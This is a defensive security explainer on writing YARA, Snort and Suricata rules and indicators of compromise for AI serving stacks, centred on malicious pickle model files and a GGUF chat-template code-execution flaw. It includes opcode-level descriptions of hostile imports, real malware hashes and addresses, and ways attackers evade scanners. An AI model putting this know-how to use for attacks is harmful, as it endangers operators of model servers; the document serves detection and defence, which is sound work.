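# Detection signatures for attacks on AI infrastructure: YARA rules, Snort and Suricata rules, and indicators of compromise

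## How detection rules work and what they can see of a model server

A detection signature, or rule, is a written pattern that a security tool compares with files, network traffic or logs. When it finds a match, the tool raises an alert, and some tools also block the file or connection. Antivirus programs and intrusion detection systems have worked this way for decades, and defenders now also write rules for the software that stores, loads and serves machine-learning models. YARA rules search files and the memory of running programs. Snort and Suricata rules, which share most of their syntax, search network traffic. Defenders also exchange indicators of compromise (IOCs), which are traces left by a particular attack, such as a file hash, domain, IP address or process name.

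The same tools protect ordinary web servers and office laptops. The parts of an AI system fit together differently, and that arrangement determines which kind of rule has any data to match against.

### The parts of a serving stack

Operators download many models from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people publish them. The model file holds the numbers ("weights") that training produced and sometimes a lot of other content. A loader, usually a library routine, turns the file back into objects in memory. The loader runs inside a model server, a program such as vLLM, Triton or Ollama that keeps the model ready and answers requests to it, mostly over HTTP. Many organisations put a gateway in front of the model server to check API keys, count usage and pass requests along. The largest models do not fit on one graphics processor, so the server may rely on worker processes, sometimes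 on several machines, that each compute a share of the model and exchange data over their own connections.

An attacker can get in through almost any of these connections. A poisoned file can arrive from the hub, a hostile request can come through the gateway, or an attacker already inside the network can connect directly to a worker.

Loading a model file saved with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can run an attacker's code. *Never a dill moment*, by the security company Trail of Bits, explains why. A pickle is a small program that an interpreter runs to rebuild the saved object when Python loads the file. The instruction GLOBAL fetches a function or class by its module and name, and REDUCE calls it with arguments that also come from the file. Legitimate models use these instructions to rebuild their objects, but the function can be anything Python can import, including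 functions that run system commands. Sometimes the import alone is enough, since Python runs a module's code when importing it. To demonstrate the attack, Trail of Bits added a call that prints "Hello World!" to a pickle of the list `[1, '2', {3: 4}]`. When Python loaded the file, it printed the greeting and then returned the list unchanged. Someone who loads a model altered in this way likewise gets a working model and has no obvious reason to investigate. A YARA rule can search for the names of the fetched functions, which are stored in the file as bytes.

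### A YARA rule taken apart

The rule below is an invention, and so is its target, a tool that copies model weights off a server.

```
rule Example_ModelGrab_Tool
{
    meta:
        description = "Tool that copies model weights"
        date = "2026-12-05"
    strings:
        $agent = "ModelGrab/1.2" ascii wide
        $path  = "/srv/models/" nocase
        $code  = { 4D 47 ?? 01 [2-4] FF }
    condition:
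        filesize < 2MB and $agent and ($path or $code)
}
```

The `meta` block describes the rule. It doesn't affect matching, as Stairwell's *Writing Your First YARA Rule* points out, but it helps whoever later has to work out why an alert fired. The *YARA Style Guide* recommends a description, an author, a date and a reference to the research behind the rule.

The `strings` section contains the patterns, which can be text, raw bytes in hexadecimal, or regular expressions, according to the YARA manual. Text is case-sensitive unless the rule's author adds `nocase`. The modifier `wide` finds text stored with two bytes per character, as it is in many compiled programs, and adding `ascii` searches for the ordinary form too. In the byte pattern, `??` matches any single byte and `[2-4]` matches a gap of two to four bytes, which helps when builds of a tool differ by an address or a length. Other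 modifiers find text that has been disguised in simple ways. `xor` tries single-byte keys, and `base64` searches for the three forms that a piece of text can take in that encoding.

Only the `condition` is required. Each string name in it is true if YARA found the string and false otherwise, and the condition combines these values with `and`, `or` and `not`. This one matches a file under two megabytes that contains the tool's name and either the folder or the byte sequence. Conditions can also count occurrences (`#a == 6`) or fix a position (`$a at 100`). The *YARA Style Guide* puts the checks on file header and size first, then the strings, then any filters against known false alarms. A size limit is a sensible habit in malware hunting, where samples are small, but a rule with this limit will skip most model files, which run to gigabytes.

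In June 2025 Victor Alvarez released version 1.0 of YARA-X, a rewrite of the program that runs YARA rules, and announced in *YARA-X is stable!* (2025) that the original would get bug fixes but no new features. About 99% of existing rules work unchanged in YARA-X, according to VirusTotal's *YARA-X 1.0.0* (2025).

### A Suricata rule, and where Snort differs

Suricata comes from a non-profit, the Open Information Security Foundation (OISF). Its rules have a fixed order, which Suricata's *Rules Format* divides into action, header and options. Here is another made-up rule, this time for a model server that should answer only to colleagues:

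```
alert http $EXTERNAL_NET any -> $HOME_NET 8000 (msg:"Outside request for model list"; flow:established,to_server; http.method; content:"GET"; http.uri; content:"/v1/models"; sid:1000001; rev:1;)
```

The action is `alert`; `drop` would also discard the packet, and `reject` would do both and send the sender an error. The protocol is `http`. The source address and port come next, followed by an arrow and the destination address and port. `$HOME_NET` and `$EXTERNAL_NET` are variables that each site defines for its own network, and the arrow limits the match to requests. In the brackets, `msg` is the text of the alert. Each `content` is a string to look for, and the name before it gives the part of the request to search, so "GET" must be the method and "/v1/models" must appear in the URL. The `sid` is the rule's identifying number, and `rev` is its revision. Suricata reassembles packets and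 normalises the request before comparing, so a path split across two packets still matches.

Requests for a model server's list of models are common, and many programs make one when they start up. The example is therefore a policy rule, which flags use that the organisation does not allow, even though the request is well-formed.

A detection rule can be as simple as a search for literal text. OISF's *Suricata User Guide* (2024) has new users test their installation with rule 2100498, which matches the text `uid=0(root)` in any traffic. A Unix machine prints that text when someone with full control runs the command `id`, so its appearance on the network may mean that an intruder has checked their privileges. The guide triggers the rule by fetching a web page that contains the text, which raises the alert even though nobody has broken in.

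Snort, which Cisco maintains, is older than Suricata. Anyone who can read a Suricata rule can read a Snort one, but the syntax differs enough that a rule written for one may not load in the other. Snort 3, the current version, attaches modifiers to the content with commas, as in `content:"evil", nocase;`, where Suricata closes the option first and writes `nocase;` after it. Snort's buffer names use an underscore (`http_uri`) instead of a dot. Addresses and ports are optional, so a header can be as short as `alert http`, and rules about files in transit can use `alert file`. The `drop` action discards one packet, while `block` also discards the rest of the session. Snort 3's syntax also differs from version 2's, so Snort's manual recommends converting older rules with snort2lua and checking the result.

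Some differences are easy to miss because the rule loads without an error. Suricata's *Differences From Snort*, which compares it with Snort 2.9, gives the example of `urilen:2<>10`, which tests the length of the web address. Snort includes 2 and 10 in the range and Suricata does not, so an address of exactly ten characters matches in Snort but not in Suricata.

Ports matter more for model servers because vLLM listens on port 8000 by default and Ollama on 11434, neither of which is a standard web port. Snort 2.9 parsed web traffic only on ports that an administrator had configured, whereas Suricata recognises HTTP on nearly any port. Snort 3 also detects the protocol itself, but Snort's *service* page describes the `service` option as an "OR ports" statement. A rule with port 8000 in the header and `service:http` among the options therefore applies to HTTP on any port and to all traffic sent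 to port 8000.

### What encryption hides

A network sensor reads a copy of the packets that pass one point in the network, and it can read plain HTTP requests in full. For example, one published Snort rule covers MLflow, a platform for tracking experiments and storing models. The rule, *SERVER-WEBAPP MLflow artifact_location directory traversal attempt*, checks the `artifact_location` field in the JSON of requests to /mlflow/experiments/create for path traversal sequences ("../"), which lead out of a permitted folder.

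Over HTTPS the sensor cannot match the method, path, headers or body, because all of them are encrypted. The test rule above fires on the guide's test page because the page arrives over port 80, the port for unencrypted web traffic. It would not fire if the same page arrived over HTTPS.

When traffic is encrypted, a sensor can still see the addresses and ports, the timing and volume of traffic, and the opening of the encrypted session. In that opening, the client normally sends the name of the host it wants in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI), so that the server can choose the right certificate. Suricata can match on the SNI, the version of the encryption protocol and fields of the certificate, although the newest version, TLS 1.3, encrypts the certificate too. Emerging Threats' *Ruleset Update Summary* (2024), the change list of a widely used rule collection, includes two kinds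 of rule for domains of the password-stealing malware Lumma, one matching the DNS lookup of the name and the other matching the name in the SNI. Some malware already uses encrypted DNS, which hides the lookup from the first kind of rule.

The remedy is to put the sensor where the traffic is unencrypted. For incoming requests to a model server, that often means behind the gateway, if the gateway decrypts requests and passes them on as plain HTTP. Every request then arrives from the gateway's address, so a list of hostile IP addresses is no use there unless the gateway copies the original address into a header. The made-up Suricata rule would also stop matching, because its source is `$EXTERNAL_NET` and the gateway is inside the network. For outgoing traffic, large companies may run inspection proxies that decrypt, examine and re-encrypt it, but most smaller companies don't.

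Traffic among the worker processes never passes a sensor at the edge of the network, and if the workers share one machine, it does not cross the network at all. When it does cross the network, much of it uses protocols other than HTTP, so a rule that searches for a URL cannot match it.

### Rules on the host and in the logs

Software on the server can avoid the encryption problem because it observes programs and connections from inside. Elastic's rule *Ollama API Accessed from External Network* checks the machine's record of network connections and raises an alert when Ollama accepts one from an outside address, without inspecting the request. Elastic wrote the rule because Ollama has no built-in authentication, so anyone who can reach an exposed copy can use it.

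A behavioural rule matches what a program does, whatever exploit caused it. The usual example is a model server that starts a command shell. Very few operators have a reason to do this, but it is often the first thing an intruder tries after gaining the ability to run code.

Logs are the easiest source to collect, but they contain the least detail. Splunk's *Ollama Excessive API Requests* extracts the status code, response time, client address, method and path from each line of Ollama's access log, then looks for one client making many requests in a short time. Splunk notes that such logs "do not establish malicious intent"; a colleague's batch job can look just like an attack in those five fields.

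| Part of the stack | Rules that can look there | What they can match | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub and download | YARA or a model scanner on the file; network rules on the transfer | File contents; the hub's host name | Contents of an HTTPS download, for a network sensor |
| Model file on disk | YARA rules, hashes | Text, bytes, function names in a pickle | Anything that compression or encoding hides |
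| Loader and model server | Behavioural rules, YARA on memory | New processes, files, outgoing connections | Misuse that stays within normal requests |
| Client to gateway | Suricata or Snort rules | Addresses, ports, SNI | Path, headers and body under HTTPS |
| Gateway to model server | Suricata or Snort rules, access logs | The full request, if this hop is unencrypted | The client's address, unless the gateway forwards it |
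| Worker processes | Internal network sensor, behavioural rules | Unexpected peers; payloads, if in the clear | Traffic within one machine, for a network sensor |

### Indicators of compromise and the pyramid of pain

An IOC is narrower than most rules. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine et al., 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, defines IOCs as observable artefacts relating to an attacker or their activities. If someone breaks into a model server and installs a cryptocurrency miner, the victim can publish the miner's hash, the IP address it came from, the domain it reports to, the odd User-Agent text that the attacker's tool sent with each request, and the fact that the model server started a shell which then fetched a program. Another organisation can load most of that list into its firewall the same day. It can also search last month's logs for the same indicators, which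 may uncover an unnoticed break-in.

How long the list stays useful depends on how easily an attacker can change what is on it. David Bianco ranked indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to replace, in a blog post of March 2013 and again within the week in *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013), and called the ranking the pyramid of pain. Hashes are at the bottom. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a whole file, and changing a single bit of the file produces an entirely different one, so an attacker can add a byte to the miner and the published hash will no longer match. IP addresses come next, because an attacker can rent access to thousands of hijacked machines, or use an anonymising service and change address without noticing. Domains are a little harder to replace, because somebody has to register and host them, and a new one can take a day or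 two to become visible across the internet. The distinctive User-Agent ranks higher, because the attacker has to work out what made the tool detectable and then fix it. Replacing a whole tool is harder still, because it takes research, development and practice.

Tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning how the attacker works, are at the top. In the example, the attacker goes from a hijacked model server to a shell to a downloaded program. A new hash or address does not change that sequence, so the attacker can avoid a rule that matches it only by finding a different method, and must do so again when defenders learn to detect the new one.

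Bianco complained that defenders focused on the wrong indicators. The security company Mandiant had just published a large report on the hacking group APT1, with lists of domains and an appendix on more than 40 of the group's tools. He saw plenty of discussion of the domains but hardly any of the tools.

The lower levels of the pyramid are also useful, and Paine and colleagues point out that indicators there tend to be more precise. A hash almost never matches the wrong file, whereas a User-Agent may belong to a common library that thousands of legitimate programs use, and behaviour can be more ambiguous still. PyTorch, for instance, can call a C++ compiler while it optimises a model, so a rule that alerts on every new process under a model server will raise false alarms during normal work. Indicators at the bottom also work better in practice than the theory suggests, because attackers do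 not always change what they could. Paine and colleagues describe lists of servers running Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack framework popular with criminals. They found, in their experience of protecting public bodies, that these lists still disrupt attacks, although they go out of date quickly and need regular refreshing.

Old indicators can also cause false alarms. Cloud providers reassign addresses, so one that an attacker used last year may now belong to an online shop. Each indicator therefore needs an expiry date, a note of what the item did in the attack, and the date someone last saw it in use. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024), more recent work from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, starts from Bianco's ranking and aims for rules that are accurate as well as hard to evade.

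### Counting false alarms and misses

A rule's accuracy is described by its number of false positives (alerts on harmless files) and false negatives (malicious files it misses). Suppose a defender scans 1,000 model files, 10 of which are malicious, and the rule raises 12 alerts. If eight alerts are for malicious files and four are for harmless ones, the rule has produced four false positives and two false negatives.

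Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of malicious files that the rule caught, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Low precision adds false alerts to an analyst's queue every day. Low recall is harder to notice because a missed file produces no alert, so the defender learns about it some other way, if at all.

Precision also depends on how rare attacks are. If the same rule runs over 100,000 files that contain the same 10 malicious ones, it still catches eight. But at its earlier rate of 4 false alarms per 990 harmless files, it now raises 404 false alarms on the 99,990 harmless files, and precision drops from 67% to just under 2%. Attacks are usually at least this rare in real traffic. Britain's Protective DNS service, which blocks lookups of known malicious domains for public bodies, handled 602 billion queries in 2021 and blocked a little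 over 160 million, or roughly one in 3,800. A precision figure from a test set that is half malware is therefore a poor guide to precision on a real network. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) tested public YARA rules against malicious and harmless samples and found many false alarms and low recall.

Rule writers can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed detections, or the reverse. Suppose two patterns each appear in 1% of harmless files and 90% of malicious ones, independently in both cases. A rule that joins them with `and` will flag only 1 in 10,000 harmless files, but it will catch 81% of the malicious ones. Joining them with `or` raises the detection rate to 99% and the false alarm rate to about 1 in 50. Patterns from the same tool are seldom independent, so the real gains and losses tend to be smaller than this arithmetic suggests,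 and the only way to measure them is to test the rule on files or traffic like those it will inspect.

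## Malicious model files: writing a YARA rule for a pickle

On 6 December 2022, the AI security company HiddenLayer published *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware* (Wickens, Janus and Bonner, 2022), which showed that a pickle could start ransomware hidden in the weights of an image-recognition model. The report prompted readers to ask whether real attackers were using pickles this way. Two weeks later, HiddenLayer's *Pickle Files* (2022) described three malicious pickles that had turned up in public repositories that year.

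### The samples and their indicators

Each of the three pickles runs a Python script when someone loads it. The script starts a stager, a small program that fetches the main malware. The stager is part of an attack framework that both criminals and penetration testers use.

| Payload | Appeared | Pickle protocol | Address contacted | Other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | January 2022 | 3 | 121.199.68[.]210 | Path `/Swb1`; User-Agent ending in `NP09; NP09; MAAU` |
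| Mythic | July 2022 | 4 | 43.142.60[.]207, port 9091 | Path `/7Iyc`; User-Agent of Internet Explorer 7 |
| Metasploit | November 2022 | 3 | 1.15.8[.]106, port 6666 | File name `favicon.ico`; passphrase `hello_i_4m_cc_12` |

(Analysts put brackets around a dot so that nobody opens a hostile address by clicking on it.)

HiddenLayer could not confirm that anyone had used the files in an attack. But other malware had used the same three addresses, which made it less likely that the files came from a research project or a paid security test.

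Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* examined a Hugging Face account that had uploaded four PyTorch files: `8TX8.pth`, `kcp.pth`, `ws.pth` and `wsc.pth`. Hugging Face was already showing a warning beside them. `kcp.pth` and `ws.pth` are 495 bytes each, far too small for a useful model. Both run a shell command that downloads a script from 194.34.254[.]219 on port 10410 and pipes it into the shell, so the script is never written to disk. `wsc.pth` contains a similar script and downloads a Linux program, `ws_linux_amd64`, from the same Hugging Face account. That program is a backdoor built with VShell, a remote-control framework. It connected to molecular-mazda-forests-shop.trycloudflare[.]com, a Cloudflare tunnel address that hides the location of the attacker's server. Rapid7 also listed port 10404 on 194.34.254[.]219, from which the downloaded scripts fetch the backdoor.

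These are the SHA-256 hashes from both companies. Rapid7 gave MD5 and SHA-1 hashes as well, but none of any kind for `8TX8.pth`.

```
Cobalt Strike pickle  391f5d0cefba81be3e59e7b029649dfb32ea50f72c4d51663117fdd4d5d1e176
Mythic pickle         806ca6c13b4abaec1755de209269d06735e4d71a9491c783651f48b0c38862d5
Metasploit pickle     9d11456e8acc4c80d14548d9fc656c282834dd2e7013fe346649152282fcc94b
kcp.pth               d0055d902fcb3a34e33a2d44a0b10f83d12b76fe5616c102613a36b44311d1b8
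ws.pth                6cb644fb1e1739b6907a86bddff7452bd965a08f21c3b70f13410e22d11b219b
wsc.pth               06b4c8c7032dc5619f18e6f0ebeae71ce06ea96b10214ca9b693cfb589c4bb6d
ws_linux_amd64        0aa6f668e4a231d2b450f27edc0037513e9f1cbb308e923f79c393e9890d8a73
```

A rule that finds the next malicious file has to match something that such pickles have in common.

### The bytes of an import

The instructions in a pickle are one-byte opcodes, which Python executes once each, from first to last, until it reaches STOP. There are no loops or tests, and some opcodes carry data, such as a piece of text, directly after them. Python's source code gives the byte for each opcode. These matter most for a rule:

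| Opcode | Byte | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO | `80` | States the protocol (the version of the pickle format) in the next byte; exists from protocol 2 |
| GLOBAL | `63`, the letter "c" | Imports a function whose module and name follow as two lines of text |
| INST | `69`, the letter "i" | An older opcode that also imports by two lines of text, then calls the result |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | `8C` | Puts a short piece of text on the stack, the machine's working pile of values |
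| MEMOIZE | `94` | Saves the top value for reuse |
| STACK_GLOBAL | `93` | Imports a function, taking module and name from the stack; exists from protocol 4 |
| REDUCE | `52`, the letter "R" | Calls a function with the arguments on the stack |
| STOP | `2E`, a full stop | Ends the pickle |

All three of HiddenLayer's samples import `exec`, the built-in Python function that runs a piece of text as code. The two protocol 3 files use GLOBAL, and the Mythic file uses STACK_GLOBAL. The same import therefore has two quite different forms on disk:

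```
GLOBAL         63  b u i l t i n s  0A  e x e c  0A
STACK_GLOBAL   8C 08  b u i l t i n s  94  8C 04  e x e c  94  93
```

`0A` is a line break, and `08` and `04` are the lengths of the two names. A text search for "builtins", a line break and "exec" finds only the first form.

Both forms are common. Python defaults to protocol 5, which uses STACK_GLOBAL, while PyTorch defaults to protocol 2 and so normally writes GLOBAL. At protocol 2, Python also translates some module names for compatibility with Python 2, such as `builtins` to `__builtin__`. Attackers can use a different protocol from PyTorch's default. HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Threat Roundup* (2023) includes a PyTorch model in the older file format whose first pickle uses protocol 4 and STACK_GLOBAL.

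REDUCE and STOP are much less useful in a rule. They are single bytes, a capital R and a full stop, and almost every sizeable file contains both. The distance from the import to REDUCE also varies, because the attacker's whole script lies in between. In the Mythic sample, that distance is more than 5,000 bytes.

### Building the rule

The simplest rule has one string, `$name = "exec"`, and the condition `$name`. It matches all three of HiddenLayer's 2022 pickles, but also anything that contains "execute", "executive" or "executable", which includes most software and many office documents. It covers only one function, so it misses two models described in HiddenLayer's 2023 report, both named `rs_dnn_dict.pt`, that open a remote shell by importing `system` from the module `posix`.

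Short strings also turn up by accident in very large files. A given four-byte sequence occurs about once in every 2^32 (4.3 billion) positions of random data, so 10 gigabytes of compressed data should contain "exec" about twice. Accidental matches are rarer in ordinary 32-bit weights. One byte in every four holds most of the number's exponent, and Wickens and colleagues observed that in a typical model this byte is nearly always `3C`, `3D`, `BC` or `BD`. None of those is a letter, so a four-letter word can hardly ever form.

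The second version looks for whole imports, in both forms:

```
rule Pickle_Dangerous_Import
{
    strings:
        // GLOBAL or INST: opcode, module, line break, name, line break
        $imp_text1  = /[ci](builtins|__builtin__)\n(exec|eval)\n/
        $imp_text2  = /[ci](os|posix|nt)\nsystem\n/
        // STACK_GLOBAL: two short strings, then 93
        $imp_stack1 = { 8C 08 62 75 69 6C 74 69 6E 73 [0-1]
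                        8C 04 (65 78 65 63 | 65 76 61 6C) [0-1] 93 }
        $imp_stack2 = { 8C (02 6F 73 | 05 70 6F 73 69 78 | 02 6E 74) [0-1]
                        8C 06 73 79 73 74 65 6D [0-1] 93 }
    condition:
        any of them
}
```

The first two patterns are regular expressions. The other two write the same names in hexadecimal, with `[0-1]` where MEMOIZE usually appears, because an optimised pickle may omit it. `system` needs three module names because Python's pickler records it under `posix` on Linux and `nt` on Windows, and someone writing a pickle by hand may use `os`.

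This version matches the two `rs_dnn_dict.pt` models as well as the three pickles from 2022, and the word "executable" no longer triggers it. It can still miss an import because STACK_GLOBAL takes the top two strings on the stack, which need not be adjacent in the file. The larger gap is that the rule lists only three functions, and Python has many more that can run code. Wickens and colleagues searched Python's standard library for an import that the scanner Fickling would not recognise, and found one in the module `runpy`. They reported it before they published.

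Adding names to the list helps, but some dangerous names also appear in harmless files. Python's own pickler writes an import of `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name, when it saves certain nested classes under protocols before 4. It also writes an import from `codecs` when it saves raw bytes under old protocols. A rule that treated either import as hostile would raise false alerts on these files.

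The second pattern also causes new false alarms. It matches a plain text list with "macos" on one line and "system" on the next, because the list contains "cos", a line break and "system". It also matches "Endpoint" with "system" on the next line, because "Endpoint" ends in `nt`.

The third version gets rid of these by checking what kind of file it has. It keeps the strings above, adds one more and replaces the condition:

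```
        $pkl = "/data.pkl"
    condition:
        any of ($imp_*) and
        (
            (uint8(0) == 0x80 and uint8(1) >= 2 and uint8(1) <= 5)
            or $imp_text1 at 0 or $imp_text2 at 0
            or (uint32be(0) == 0x504B0304 and $pkl in (0..1024))
        )
```

The first line in the brackets accepts a file that begins with PROTO and a protocol number from 2 to 5. The next accepts an older pickle, which has no such header, if it starts with the import. The last is for the ZIP archives that PyTorch writes, and accepts a file with a ZIP signature at the start and an entry called `data.pkl` in the first kilobyte.

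The rule no longer matches text lists, but it misses some malicious files that the second version would have caught. These include old-style pickles that import something harmless first and several kinds of PyTorch file. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* lists eight formats that are called PyTorch files, including one that is a tar archive and others that are ZIP archives with different contents. Someone searching a collection of suspicious files might well prefer the second version, even though it occasionally matches a word list.

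A rule that requires the import near the start of the pickle could miss some malicious models. The Cobalt Strike sample has the import in the third byte, but in the first `rs_dnn_dict.pt` model it is 392 bytes into `data.pkl`, in the middle of the data that rebuilds the model. HiddenLayer took this position as a sign that the attacker had modified PyTorch's own code, because the usual tools add a command at the beginning or the end.

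The rule also doesn't check that the file ends with STOP. Python runs a pickle as it reads it, so an attacker's code can finish before Python reaches damaged data later in the file. ReversingLabs found samples on a model hub that break shortly after their payload runs (the next section covers them and other files built to escape scanners). Harmless data can also follow STOP, because Python stops reading there.

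MaliciousPickle, the YARA rule that Wickens and colleagues published, requires a final `2E` except in files that contain the identifying bytes of PyTorch's older format. It is otherwise looser than the rule above. It looks for "posix" and "system" with one to four bytes between them, which covers both forms of the import. It also looks for "nt" and "system" with the same gap, so it matches the phrase "management system" in any English text a pickle contains. For built-in functions, it checks only the 20 bytes after the first appearance of the module's name, so a harmless import of `getattr` early in the file could hide a later import of `exec`. It does cover more functions than the rule above, including the one in `runpy`.

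### ZIP archives and compression

PyTorch files used to be pickles stored one after another. Since version 1.6, `torch.save` has written a ZIP archive by default, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026). The first entry, `data.pkl`, describes how to rebuild the model, and the weights follow as separate entries.

PyTorch stores the entries in its ZIP archives uncompressed, so the names inside `data.pkl` remain readable and a YARA rule can find them without unpacking anything. However, the archive begins with the ZIP signature and the pickle starts somewhere after it, so a rule that looks for `80` in the first byte fails on every current PyTorch file. MaliciousPickle has this limitation and cannot match either `rs_dnn_dict.pt` model as downloaded. An analyst would first have to extract `data.pkl`.

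Compression, however, would defeat all of the patterns above. The usual method for ZIP and gzip replaces repeated text with references to earlier copies and writes the remaining characters in codes of varying length, so the letters of "system" no longer line up with whole bytes. A colleague who packs a model into a `.tar.gz` before copying it to a shared drive hides its imports just as well as an attacker would. YARA does not unpack archives, so another program has to unpack them before the scan.

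| File | Name only | Whole import | Import and file type |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer's three pickles from 2022 | Match | Match | Match |
| `rs_dnn_dict.pt`, a ZIP archive | Missed | Match | Match |
| Manual with the word "executable" | False alarm | No match | No match |
| Text list: "macos", then "system" | No match | False alarm | No match |
| Large pickled text collection that includes that list | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |
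| Any of the malicious files in a `.tar.gz` | Missed | Missed | Missed |

More conditions will not solve the problem in the fifth row. A pickle can contain text as data, and that text can contain the same bytes as an import. YARA compares bytes and cannot determine which of them Python would execute.

### Parsing the pickle with Fickling

Fickling, a free tool from Trail of Bits, distinguishes imports from text stored as data. It has its own version of the pickle machine, which goes through the opcodes in order and records what each would do without executing it. Trail of Bits' *Fickling* calls this symbolic execution. The result is a short Python program equivalent to the pickle, in which both forms of import appear as the same line of Python and text stored as data appears as text. For one hostile file, Fickling reported `from posix import system` as an unsafe import and added that the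 file never used the result of the call, which is suspicious because a legitimate pickle calls a function to get an object back.

Fickling still needs some way to decide which imports are dangerous. In 2022, Wickens and colleagues ran it on an unmodified PyTorch model and got several warnings that calls such as `_rebuild_tensor_v2` "can execute arbitrary code". PyTorch uses that function to rebuild weights, so the warning would appear for practically every PyTorch model. After they added a call to `exec`, Fickling printed one more line, which flagged the call as almost certain evidence of a malicious file. A person reading the output would see the difference, but an automatic gate that rejected any file with a warning would have rejected both models.

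Trail of Bits has since added an allowlist to Fickling. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (Trail of Bits, 2025) argues that a denylist can never be complete, because it would have to include every dangerous function in virtually every Python library. The company examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories, found that most use the same few imports, and allowlisted the harmless ones. To qualify, an import must not run code, read or change parts of objects, fetch further Python objects or start another round of unpickling. Fickling can check imports against this list while a model loads and stop at the first import that is not on it.

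In Trail of Bits' own test, the allowlist caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The company made the malicious files by injecting payloads into the clean ones, so the test shows that the allowlist can detect an import added to an otherwise normal model, but it doesn't cover the variety of files that attackers make. A false positive rate of 1% would also produce 1,000 false alerts for every 100,000 clean files scanned.

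Other tests found weaker results. *SafePickle* (2026) ran four scanners, including Fickling and another model scanner called ModelScan, on 727 labelled files from Hugging Face. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 7% to 63%. For comparison, a scanner with a precision of 67% and a recall of 80% would score 73%. *SafePickle* also proposes its own scanner, which scored 90%, so the test was not disinterested, and F1 scores can't be compared directly with Trail of Bits' percentages. Still, the two sets of results together give little reason to think the problem is solved. Nice (2026), in *Detecting AI Pickling*, compared Fickling, ModelScan, PickleScan and Python's own disassembler on clean and poisoned models. Some flagged harmless models too readily, and others missed poisoned files in particular formats. Nice concluded that relying on any single tool for a pass-or-fail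 decision is brittle.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch's `torch.load` has also used an allowlist by default. It refuses any function or class outside a short list needed for plain weights, and the error message includes the name of the refused import. A logged refusal of `posix.system` is a better alert than most YARA rules produce. PyTorch can also list the unapproved imports in a file without loading it. The protection is easy to lose, however, because the same error message includes instructions for switching it off, and PyTorch recommends doing so for old files that contain a whole model object.

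Where a parser can run, its result for a single pickle is more reliable than a YARA match. But YARA can search a disk full of unidentified files or the memory of a running program, and most organisations already have somewhere to run it. It makes sense to find candidate pickles with the YARA rule, then parse them with Fickling.

### A model file without a pickle

Trail of Bits advises avoiding pickles altogether and using a format that holds only data. Such a format prevents the imports described above, but the program that reads the file can reintroduce the danger.

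GGUF, a popular format for language models, contains no pickle. It stores named settings alongside the weights, and one of these, `tokenizer.chat_template`, sets how a conversation is arranged into the text that the model receives. The template is written in Jinja2, a templating language also used to generate web pages. On 20 April 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, warned that the model server SGLang processed these templates without a sandbox when it handled requests to `/v1/rerank`, its endpoint for sorting documents by relevance (CVE-2026-5760). A hostile template could therefore run any Python code on the server.

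The code in this file runs when the first request reaches `/v1/rerank`, whereas a malicious pickle runs its code as it is loaded. Somebody who tests a new model by loading it in isolation and watching for odd behaviour would therefore see none.

CERT/CC recommended Jinja2's sandboxed mode and said that SGLang's maintainers had not replied. A fix followed on 29 April and is in version 0.5.11, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*. On the day of the warning, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew only of demonstration code, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports earlier flaws of the same class in the llama_cpp_python package in 2024 and in vLLM in late 2025.

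Every pattern in the pickle rule is useless here, and Fickling has nothing to parse. A rule for GGUF has to look at the template:

```
rule GGUF_Template_Reaches_Python
{
    strings:
        $key = "tokenizer.chat_template"
        $py1 = "__globals__"
        $py2 = "popen"
    condition:
        uint32be(0) == 0x47475546 and
        any of ($py*) in (@key[1]..@key[1]+65536)
}
```

The number in the condition is "GGUF" in hexadecimal. The two short strings are names that a template needs only to access Python's internals, and both are on Wiz's list of things to look for. That list also includes `{{`, which is ordinary Jinja2 syntax found in nearly every legitimate chat template. The exploit also needs a particular sentence from the prompt of Qwen3 reranking models, but legitimate copies of those models presumably contain it too.

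The range in the last line limits the search to the 64 kilobytes after the setting's name, because a GGUF file also stores the model's vocabulary, which may well include `popen` if the model has learned to write Python. The rule will still raise a false alarm if that vocabulary item falls within the range. It will also miss a template that builds those names from smaller pieces, so it is best treated as a rule for the published exploit and close copies of it.

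### Which indicators to look for first

The dangerous import is the most useful indicator for finding pickles that nobody has reported yet, because attackers can encrypt almost everything else. The Metasploit sample encrypts its injection code and computes the stager from one enormous number, so a rule for known Metasploit code would not match the file on disk. The import of `exec` stays unencrypted because Python needs it to start the decryption. Matching on imports of `exec` and `system` also catches files that otherwise have little in common. `exec` appears in all three of the 2022 pickles and in a fourth model from 2023, and `system` appears in both `rs_dnn_dict.pt` files. When HiddenLayer reported the three 2022 pickles in February 2023, none of the antivirus products on VirusTotal, a service that runs many of them on each uploaded file, detected any of the three.

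The second thing to match is the embedded command. `kcp.pth` and `ws.pth` have different hashes, but their commands differ only by one letter in the script's name, so one string would match both. A broader pattern that matches any download piped into a shell would still work if the attacker changed servers. On its own, that pattern would also flag the installation instructions for a lot of legitimate software, but a pickle has little legitimate reason to contain such a command. An attacker can evade the pattern by encoding the command, as the Metasploit sample shows.

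Commands also leave traces when they run. Datadog, a monitoring company, has a behavioural rule that detects a Python process loading a PyTorch model and then starting a shell. This rule should catch the Rapid7 files however the command is disguised. It would probably miss the Cobalt Strike and Mythic pickles, which load their stagers directly into the Python process's memory and don't need a shell.

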